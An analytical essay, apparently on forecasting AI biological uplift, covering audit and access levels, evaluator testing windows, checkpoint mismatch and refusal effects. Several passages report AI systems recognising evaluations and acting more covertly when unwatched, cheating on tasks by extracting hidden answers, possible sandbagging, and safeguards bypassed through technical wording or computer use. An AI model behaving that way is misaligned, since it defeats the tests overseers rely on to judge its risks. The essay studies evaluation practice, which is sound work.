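At AAL-1, a small team tests several versions of one system, can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, and sees a limited amount of internal information. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It takes the company's statements largely at face value, so it would miss anything the company hid, as well as abilities that only skilled prompting reveals. The paper's sample conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. A forecasting question that left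 out the three-week limit would overstate the auditor's conclusion. The authors count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads records of release decisions and interviews staff in several departments. It checks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its real ability. It also confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio took OpenAI's word for this. Such an audit should reveal whether a company reported only its favourable results, but it could still miss a problem in an area the auditor didn't sample, or a well-organised fraud.

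At AAL-3, the auditor may examine any system, process or decision over several years, including the model's internal workings and training data. Someone other than the company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports. Certification weakens automatically when something important changes, so an old verdict can't keep applying to a new product. The authors would regard a conclusion at this level as highly likely to be true, but they add that someone who expected the company to take every chance to deceive its auditors still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes were very high.

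AAL-4 is designed to satisfy that person. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, and tamper-evident records and checks on the computing hardware would expose even fairly small hidden training runs. The authors borrow the idea from arms control verification and consider AAL-4 infeasible today. For now they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

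These levels measure how far an auditor can rule out error and deception by the company, not how well its tests predict an attack. An AAL-4 auditor could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer gave a particular multiple-choice test to exactly the model it released, but that wouldn't show whether a novice could make a virus with the model's help.

### Laws and pledges

Audits like these need companies that agree to them or governments that require them. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have independent outside evaluations, including after release, at least when they can find qualified evaluators. That condition could matter a good deal, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on evaluating frontier AI from outside. The code gives 20 business days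 as an indication of adequate time for most model evaluations. Signing is voluntary, but signatories are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits starting in 2028, so they can't help resolve forecasting questions that close before then. California's two new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, cover verification standards and a registry of evaluators, but a registry doesn't require developers to hire anyone on it.

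Companies' pledges have moved faster. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, the two companies and several others signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate and what they may see.

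Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six METR employees have company computers and office space, and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

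SecureBio is the evaluator best placed to judge biological uplift, so for questions on that subject its terms at Anthropic matter more than METR's, and they are much stricter. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR has the third. NDTV reports that SecureBio is in the first, which gives evaluators the least freedom to publish. They make narrow investigations and need approval to publish what they conclude. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider wider access and publication rights afterwards.

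On 16 November, OpenAI signed assessment agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at the company and publish two reports. It can publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to attest. The first assessments concern whether models act against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would catch them. None of the four assessors has been asked to judge whether OpenAI's models help people make weapons.

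### What the extra access buys

Defenders of summaries have a good reply to all this, which is that an auditor's verdict is itself an attestation. The public doesn't see the evidence the auditor saw, so readers must still decide whether to believe the verdict.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence can be missing from a published verdict, even when an outside group has deep access and an agreed right to discuss redactions. The assessment, which Anthropic says is separate from the embedded work, concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research, not weapons. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

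ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) summarises the main finding: Anthropic is developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary and safer.

METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are still quite uncertain about it. This supports the sceptics' case more than the redactions do. A competent auditor's summary loses little when the evidence is clear, because other experts would have reached the same conclusion. But if the evidence is ambiguous, the conclusion depends on the auditor's judgement, which outside experts can't test without the material.

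Still, a reader learns more from METR's report than from an ordinary summary. METR includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. They also know that the company did not choose the conclusion. In the invented example, an evaluator might write "no significant uplift" in 60% of the cases where uplift was real. An auditor who can repeat the developer's tests, confirm which model it released and see the results it left out should do so less often. The forecaster still can't calculate the rate, but she has better grounds for thinking it is closer to 20%.

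A strict sceptic would therefore not use SecureBio's sentence about GPT-5.6 Sol to resolve a question about whether uplift exists, but might accept a similar sentence from an AAL-2 auditor that had seen the comparison behind it. No such audit of biological uplift has been announced at either OpenAI or Anthropic. Until one appears, a platform that adopted this standard would have to resolve most of these questions as Ambiguous, and forecasters would never receive a score for them.

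## The case for resolving on what was published and forecasting that

A question writer can avoid many of these Ambiguous resolutions by asking whether a named organisation will state by a deadline that a model gives meaningful uplift. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI and SecureBio can check whether GPT-5.6 Sol gives experts meaningful uplift, but anyone can check that SecureBio published a sentence saying so, and when. Forecasters should keep their prediction about the statement separate from their opinion on whether the uplift exists.

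Metaculus similarly calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor question and prefers one about the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. The score isn't the same thing as collapse, but people who disagree about the state of American democracy can still agree on which number the report contains. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide by the forecasting company FutureSearch, uses the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" The question has no single answer, because "expand" could mean announcing the driverless taxi service, getting permission to test cars there or carrying the first paying customer, and these events might be months apart. FutureSearch advises writers to decide which event counts and to name the document that would prove it. "Provides uplift" is at least as loose as "expand", since it could refer to a benchmark score, an expert's impression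 or a laboratory study.

### The Metaculus question on a "High" CBRN score

Metaculus (2024) asked forecasters whether OpenAI would report, as of December 31st 2025, that an AI system had a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). The question is a good example of this approach and of how it can go wrong. The phrase "pre-mitigation score" comes from the first version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI scored each model before and after adding safeguards, and could deploy only models whose score after safeguards was Medium or lower. If OpenAI reported a pre-mitigation High by the deadline, the answer was YES, whatever the evidence behind the score and even if OpenAI was mistaken.

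The question opened on 4 December 2024, and Metaculus expected to resolve it on 1 January 2026. In July 2025 the combined prediction of its nine forecasters was 40%. The question came from a larger survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Their median for this item was 30%, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI.

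In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework with a version that had three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. That May, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), the organisers' update on their survey, said that the CBRN question would resolve as Ambiguous because OpenAI now tracked these risks differently. It also quoted OpenAI's earlier warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Forecasters therefore had good reason to expect an announcement soon, but not one that used the question's wording.

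OpenAI announced ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, on 17 July 2025. It was the first product OpenAI classified as High for biological risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). *Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that OpenAI chose this classification without definitive evidence that the system had reached the threshold.

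The survey's organisers had expected an Ambiguous resolution, but Epoch AI lists the final outcome as YES. On Metaculus, the same question was still unresolved on 16 July 2026, more than six months after it was due, and the page showed a 10% chance.

Both YES and a refusal to resolve are defensible. Under the old framework, a model was High if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it helped enough that anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, could create a CBRN threat. The new High level covers meaningful help to novices, which is close to the second of those standards, so a resolver who cared about the question's purpose would choose YES. But Metaculus tries to resolve every question on its written text, and the new framework has no "pre-mitigation score" on "CBRN". Another reason for doubt is that OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High as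 a precaution, which is arguably different from reporting it "as having" a High score.

Two other survey questions, on whether OpenAI would report a Medium score on cybersecurity and on model autonomy, had nearly identical wording. They caused no such trouble, because the wording worked as long as OpenAI kept the scorecard it referred to. Binksmith and colleagues resolved both YES early in 2025, because OpenAI's Deep Research had reached Medium on cybersecurity and its o3-mini model had reached Medium on autonomy before the framework changed. Both questions also resolved YES on Metaculus.

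Epoch AI infers more from the CBRN outcome than the question supports. It concludes that forecasters underestimated how much language models could help non-experts, and that GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar". That may be true, but in September 2026 OpenAI was still describing a later model, Astra, as High only as a precaution. The YES resolution is evidence of what OpenAI published in 2025. Forecasters who said 30% may have judged uplift correctly but underestimated how readily OpenAI would use the label.

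### Other questions that rest on a developer's report

The problem with precaution is clearer on Manifold, a prediction market where users write the questions. One question asked whether Anthropic would announce before the end of 2025 that one of its AI systems was ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3, a tier in Anthropic's safety policy). Anthropic had activated the safeguards for that tier with Claude Opus 4, and the user who wrote the question planned to resolve it YES the next day. A trader then quoted Anthropic's statement that it had not yet determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold, and the user held off.

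Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher*, by the same author, has a definition that would have settled this dispute. Anthropic or its leaders must assert the level "clearly, credibly, and without hedging", so a precautionary activation would not be enough.

FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* has the opposite rule. It resolves YES if, before 21 May 2027, Anthropic either formally states that a model crosses any of its next-tier thresholds or activates equivalent safeguards. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share offering that it had determined it met its threshold for AI research and development. It based this on expected progress and overall acceleration, not on what its current models had been observed to do. FutureSearch treats the filing as a strong precursor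 that doesn't resolve the question. Even a formal determination in a legal document can fail to meet the criteria if it is about the company's future when the question is about a model.

A single verb can have the same effect. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the* (2025) covers the High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry. It opened on 1 July 2025, and its only forecaster predicted 14 April 2026 for High. If a precautionary designation counts as a report that a system "has achieved" the level, OpenAI reported High 16 days after the question opened, about nine months before the forecast date. If it doesn't count, the question would stay open even after the designation of Astra.

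### Forecasting what one researcher will conclude

Some question writers resolve on one person's opinion instead of a published statement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, runs the Manifold question *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first*. He promised to pick the threshold he was at least 90% confident that some system had met first, whether or not its developer had released it. This design doesn't depend on OpenAI's choice of words. But traders were trying to predict Mowshowitz's judgement as well as the technology, and they soon asked him what the CBRN threshold meant, including whether a long-known chemical agent would count and whether a list of steps was enough without a way to get the materials.

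An earlier experiment suggests that people can predict an evaluator's conclusions fairly well. Its organisers recruited Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the factual claims in books, to judge claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. She picked ten claims and spent three minutes on each, making a first estimate of how likely it was to be true. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. The organisers paid them partly according to how much they improved on the group's combined forecast. Nobody knew which claims she would go on to judge, so forecasters had an incentive to work on all of them.

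She judged eight randomly chosen claims in six hours. Before reaching a conclusion, she could read the forecasters' sources and reasoning but not their probabilities and opinions, which the organisers had removed. She then saw the full comments and did not change any of her conclusions. To test her consistency, she spent three more hours on each of two claims and reread her notes on the others a week later. The organisers judged her highly consistent.

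The combined forecast of 19 people, mostly from circles with an interest in forecasting, scored on average about as well as giving a 70% chance to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about as badly as giving such an event a 5% chance, and so did the forecasts of a second group, hired through an online work platform. The hired group didn't know that Van Nostrand would judge the claims, so it couldn't study her earlier work. It also had less time and made simpler forecasts, so not knowing the judge can't explain the whole difference.

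The organisers called this an exploration, not a rigorous experiment, and added the hired group only after the first part was over. Van Nostrand's access to the forecasters' reasoning may also have moved her conclusions closer to their predictions. Most importantly, the scores measure how well people predicted her conclusions, and would have been just as good if she had been wrong about the Industrial Revolution.

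An uplift question is also harder because the evaluator may never receive the model, or may reach a conclusion it can't publish, and its silence usually resolves the question NO. By contrast, when Van Nostrand didn't judge a claim, the organisers left it unscored, and when she did, nobody could stop her from giving her conclusion.

### The gap between the two probabilities

A little arithmetic shows how far the forecast of a statement can lie from the forecast of uplift. Let p be the probability that uplift exists. Let s be the chance that the evaluator makes a qualifying positive statement if it does, and f the chance that it makes one if it doesn't. Then

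P(YES) = ps + (1 − p)f

The first term covers cases where uplift exists and the evaluator reports it, and the second covers false alarms. The values below are illustrative assumptions, since nobody has measured s or f for any evaluator.

Suppose p = 0.4, s = 0.5 and f = 0.05. The probability of real uplift followed by a statement is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so the total probability of a statement is 0.23. A forecaster who thinks there is a 40% chance of uplift should therefore enter 23%, and she would lose points on average by entering 40%.

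Once the question resolves, she can update her probability of uplift. After a YES, it is 0.20 ÷ 0.23, or 0.87. After a NO, it is 0.20 ÷ 0.77, or 0.26, because half of the cases with uplift also end in NO. If the evaluator were more likely to detect and announce real uplift, so that s = 0.8, a NO would be much stronger evidence against uplift.

| | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| P(YES) | 0.23 | 0.35 |
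| Probability of uplift after YES | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Probability of uplift after NO | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The change in s barely affects the probability of uplift after a YES but halves it after a NO. How to interpret a forecast before the question resolves also depends on s. If the platform shows 23% and f is 0.05, a reader who believes s is 0.5 should infer a 40% chance of uplift, while one who believes s is 0.8 should infer 24%. And if s is 0.5, a well-calibrated forecast cannot exceed 50%, even when everyone is certain the uplift is real.

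It is easier to estimate s in steps. Suppose that uplift exists, and give each step its probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

- the evaluator tests the model: 0.9;
- its tests bring out the dangerous ability: 0.8;
- it states a positive judgement in its findings: 0.8;
- that judgement reaches the public in words that satisfy the question: 0.85.

These chances multiply to about 0.49, so about half of the cases fail at some step even though no single chance looks low. The second step depends heavily on the access terms, such as whether the evaluator gets a helpful-only model.

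A writer can remove the first step by annulling the question if no test takes place. Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies* has a related clause that resolves the market without a winner if Anthropic announces a policy that would prevent disclosure. Such clauses are sensible, but in this example annulment would lower the probability of uplift after a NO only from 0.26 to 0.24, because in most of the lost cases the evaluator tested the model but published nothing that counts.

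Forecasters can also get s wrong in the other direction. On Cybench, a benchmark of professional hacking-competition tasks, the survey's median forecast for the best score of 2025 was 62%, and the result was 82%. Epoch AI attributes part of the error to respondents who expected companies to avoid reporting high scores for fear of more scrutiny. It thinks the same mistake explains a small part of the low forecast on the CBRN question.

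The value of f depends on what the question accepts as a YES. An evaluator that writes "this model gives novices uplift" makes a definite claim, so an f of 0.05 may be reasonable. A developer may apply precautionary designations to many models that provide no uplift, which would make f higher. If f were 0.4 and s were 0.8, P(YES) would be 0.56, and a YES would raise the probability of uplift only from 0.40 to 0.57. Treating OpenAI's High label as proof that its models help novices overstates the evidence in roughly this way.

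### Two evaluators with the same access

Naming two evaluators could make a NO more informative, depending on whether they could fail for the same reason. Suppose each has the four-step chances above and a 0.05 chance of a false alarm, and neither makes a positive statement. If their work were independent at every step, the probability of uplift would be 0.16, compared with 0.26 if only one evaluator were named and made no positive statement.

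But if the developer gives both evaluators the same checkpoint, with the same refusals, for the same week, an ability that stays hidden from one will probably stay hidden from the other. Suppose the first two steps succeed or fail together for both evaluators, and only the last two are independent. Then, when uplift exists, both stay silent 35% of the time instead of 26%, and their silence lowers the probability of uplift only to 0.21. If the second evaluator's result always matched the first's, it would add no information.

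When two evaluators agree that a model is dangerous, their agreement is also weaker evidence if they used the same methods. For example, both might run the same virology questions and overestimate how much a model with a high score would help an attacker. A second evaluator adds the most information when its access or methods differ from the first's, such as when one tests the model that customers will use and the other tests a helpful-only version.

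### The objection that such questions measure publicity

People who care about biological weapons want to know what a model can do, and may see little point in forecasting what an evaluator's report will contain. The question can resolve NO for a dangerous model because a contract restricts what the evaluator can publish, or YES for a harmless model because the evaluator is outspoken. Forecasters would then be rewarded for understanding contracts and communications departments. Readers may also mistake a forecast of 23% on a question about biological weapons for the risk itself.

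The question writer can accept all of this and reply that the usual alternative has the same defect, only less visibly. If a question is titled "Will this model give novices uplift?" but resolves on SecureBio's statement, its P(YES) is still 0.23 under the first set of assumptions. Despite its title, Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation for high-school educated* resolves YES if any one of several things happens by the end of 2029. Its six traders gave it a 70% chance, which is a forecast that at least one of those things will happen. One is an explicit statement by UK AISI or the Frontier Model Forum that AI has materially lowered the barriers for non-experts. New regulations or export controls that cite the risk would also be enough, and a government could issue those before anyone had shown uplift.

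Published judgements also have consequences of their own. Under OpenAI's policy, a High designation triggers stronger safeguards whether or not the model helps novices, so a forecast of the designation is useful to anyone who needs to know when those safeguards will take effect.

Forecasters can make the publicity easier to see by predicting parts of it separately. For example, an administrator can resolve questions about whether a named evaluator will test a model before release and whether it will publish its own report within a month. The answers would help readers estimate the first and last steps of s. A platform could also invite forecasters to record their estimate of p beside the scored forecast, so that nobody has to infer one from the other.

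Part of the objection still holds, however, because no platform could score those estimates of p. Scores on resolved questions would show over time who is good at predicting statements. Checking whose values of p, s and f were accurate would require a set of models for which the truth about uplift later became known, and a real attack is one of the few ways that could happen.

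## What evaluators were given to test, and for how long

An evaluator can report only the abilities that its tests reveal, and those depend largely on the terms of its access to the model. This matters most when the evaluator finds nothing, so defenders and sceptics of attestations disagree first about how much access an evaluator needs to support a negative finding.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three dimensions: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how long they have. None of the paper's five authors lists a developer as an employer.

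### Model access, information and time

An evaluator with black-box access sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access lets the evaluator see and change the model's internal states. A black-box evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so its findings depend on how good it is at prompting. It must also ask a question many times to learn how often the model answers correctly. A grey-box evaluator can estimate this better from fewer attempts, because it can read the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word.

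Developers can help evaluators decide what to test by sharing information about the training data, the product's setup, their own test results and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model made a piece of code 190 times faster when Anthropic ran the model with its standard software, and 427 times faster with an experimental version of that software. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold gain represents about 40 hours of expert work. An outside evaluator who didn't know about the experimental version would have placed the model below the 300-fold mark.

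Evaluators often have to take this information on trust. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025. OpenAI assured METR that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious problems, because they lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how careful checking can change a result. METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, a length it calls the model's time horizon. After reading through many failed attempts, METR identified seven faulty tasks, and removing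 them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. It had also found 14 attempts in which the model cheated, and counting those as successes would have raised the original estimate to about 3 hours 48 minutes. An evaluator without time to read the attempts could therefore have understated or overstated the model's ability.

The dimensions also affect each other. A long internal report is of little use to an evaluator who has only three days. Access to the model's probabilities can partly make up for a short window because the evaluator needs fewer attempts.

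### The proposed access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only model, the chain of thought, and filters that the evaluator can switch off | system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), dual-use topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of the safeguards | at least 20 business days | minor updates and low-risk models |
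| AL2 | adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and the filters' responses | adds a detailed description of internal test methods | at least 20 business days | significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | adds full access to internal states and to the filters themselves | adds full internal reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | more than 20 business days | release decisions that depend on the result |

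They match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice, but acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation and that they had only public information about current access.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, borrows the AL labels but puts the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both at AL1. An evaluator that had both but no other grey-box access would be at AL1 under Charnock and colleagues' scheme and could claim AL2 under RUSI's, so a forecasting question that requires "AL2 access" should name the paper it means or list the access it requires.

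METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a railfree version and the raw chain of thought, which covers most of the model access in the original AL1. SecureBio had no helpful-only version of GPT-5.5, so its access to that model fell short of AL1 regardless of how long it had to test.

### Documented testing windows

Developers and evaluators disclose the length of some testing windows. The fullest public list is miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. miclchen tells readers who need verified information to consult the original sources. The rows marked "second-hand" below come only from that list and need checking before anyone uses them to resolve a question.

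| Model | Evaluator | Documented window | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | second-hand, miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | second-hand, miclchen |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | three weeks | second-hand, miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI and Apollo Research | less than a week | Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic |
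| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | second-hand, miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | one week, with at least 2 to 3 days of adversarial testing | second-hand, miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | one week | second-hand, miclchen |
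| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | SecureBio's own report |

None of these windows reaches 20 business days, which the EU's code describes as adequate for most evaluations and AEF-1 describes as often necessary for substantially new systems. GPT-5 comes closest, with a three-week evaluation, although METR reportedly received a first checkpoint four weeks before release. The table may not represent the industry, since many developers and evaluators give no figure. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI provided but not how long METR had access.

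Even a published figure can overstate the useful time. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how two weeks can shrink:

- On 4 November 2025 METR received an early checkpoint, and on 7 November another one.
- On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was to be the final one.
- On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint, and that it should ideally run its evaluations again.
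- On 14 November it sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR collected its results for the final model after the warning about the bug, so it had about two days to produce them before the preliminary report and at most a week before it published on 19 November. A reader who knew only that the evaluation took "two weeks" would have overestimated how long METR spent on these results.

### Checkpoint mismatch

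A checkpoint mismatch occurs when the evaluator tests one version of a model and the developer releases another. Later training may add abilities, so a negative finding about an early checkpoint may not hold for the released model. It may also strengthen refusals, so even after a positive finding, customers may get less help from the released model than the evaluator got from the early checkpoint.

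UK AISI had three days to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6. It later confirmed to Anthropic that its conclusions also appeared to be representative of the final model. A statement like this helps a resolver, who would otherwise have to guess whether the findings apply to the final model.

Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4.6 did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, and others on cyber tests. For its safety decision, it compiled the scores that any snapshot had achieved. This is a cautious way to check whether a model might have crossed a threshold, but the released model may not have achieved every score in the assessment. A question about whether "Opus 4.6 scores above" some level could therefore resolve YES on a result from a version that nobody outside Anthropic can use.

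More testing time can worsen the mismatch between the version tested and the version released. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly during the 20 business days before release, so an evaluator that starts early may spend most of its time on a version unlike the final one. The evaluator can reduce this problem by developing its tests on early checkpoints and repeating the most important tests on the release candidate, provided the developer leaves a few days between finishing the model and releasing it.

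### Safeguards on or off

A test with the safeguards off comes closer to measuring what an attacker could get by defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. An evaluator could truthfully write "the model did not help with our task" after either kind of test, but this suggests that the model lacks the ability only if the safeguards were off, because otherwise the result might reflect a refusal. An evaluator that can read the chain of thought has a better chance of telling a refusal from a failure, because the model may have worked out the answer there before declining to give it.

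Refusals also distort comparisons between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 refused about 60% of UK AISI's tasks on AI safety research, while Opus 4.6 refused 26%. If an evaluator counted refusals as failures, Opus 4.6 would look much more capable even if its ability were the same. Biological tests have the same weakness, so a forecaster who sees a score jump between two models should check the refusal rates before concluding that the newer model knows more.

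A refusal in one setting also doesn't guarantee a refusal in another. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 reliably refused ordinary requests for help making controlled drugs, but occasionally answered equivalent requests in technical language. In a small Anthropic pilot where the model could operate a computer with ordinary office software, it put detailed instructions for producing mustard gas into a spreadsheet. Some kinds of misuse in that pilot were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. An outside evaluator with only a chat window would probably have overestimated the safeguards.

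### Apollo Research's declined assessment

Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 for signs that it might deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave it. Apollo received an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no instances of egregious misalignment. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. In a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, it said that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

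Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed the model's remarks about being evaluated, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A model may therefore behave well in a test partly because it has recognised the test, and a black-box evaluator cannot edit the reasoning to find out. Apollo would itself use the access it is asking for, but the experiment is a good argument for granting it.

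Apollo, which declined to give a verdict, advises readers to leave their estimate of the model's alignment unchanged. A forum post, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, objects that Anthropic treated the episode as a procedural detail when it should have treated it as a warning. The post is right that it is a warning about the tests, because other evaluators were using tests with the same weakness. UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research by Opus 4.6, but listed evaluation awareness among the limitations of that finding. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of UK AISI's interactions, far less often than its predecessors did. But when UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than its predecessors, so it may know that it is being tested even when it doesn't mention it.

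The decision not to give a verdict is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, though not negligible. It agreed even though it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

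A published refusal to judge is also more informative than silence, since readers learn that Apollo tested the model and then stopped, and why. Readers have more reason to believe Apollo's verdicts when they have seen it withhold one.

The episode doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 helps people make weapons, because Apollo wasn't testing for that. Evaluation awareness matters for uplift mainly if a model deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous abilities. METR looked for signs of this in the reasoning in 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found none, but said it had only weak evidence that the model wasn't misleading it.

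### Why a positive finding survives poor access better

One confirmed success shows that a model can do a task, but how much its failures show depends partly on the number of attempts. Suppose an evaluator has time to give a model ten attempts at a laboratory planning problem, and the model fails them all. A model that solves the problem in 26% of attempts would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so the test does not convincingly rule out a success rate that high. If the model failed 100 times in a row, the same reasoning would leave open a success rate of about 3%. Even that might be enough for an attacker who can try the problem every day for months and recognise a correct answer.

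These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the evaluator draws out the model's full ability. Repeating a test 100 times doesn't help if the model refuses every time or the evaluator lacks the right software. In the earlier formula, poor access mostly lowers s (the chance that real uplift leads to a positive statement) rather than raising f (the chance of a false alarm), so it weakens a NO far more than a YES.

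Positive findings can still be wrong. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had evaluated on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of these a robust measurement. An evaluator that didn't notice the cheating would have counted those attempts as successes and reported an ability it hadn't measured.

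METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR had better access to the model than most evaluators get, and its conclusion may well be correct, but its partial reliance on OpenAI's scores makes the conclusion less independent than readers might assume from the list of model versions METR received.

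### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Developers worry first about theft and leaks. An outsider can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to its next words. Someone with a helpful-only model could use it for an attack, and an evaluator that works for several developers could unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to identify seven kinds of security risk from outside access, including theft of the model, stolen login details, and access that continues after the evaluation should have ended.

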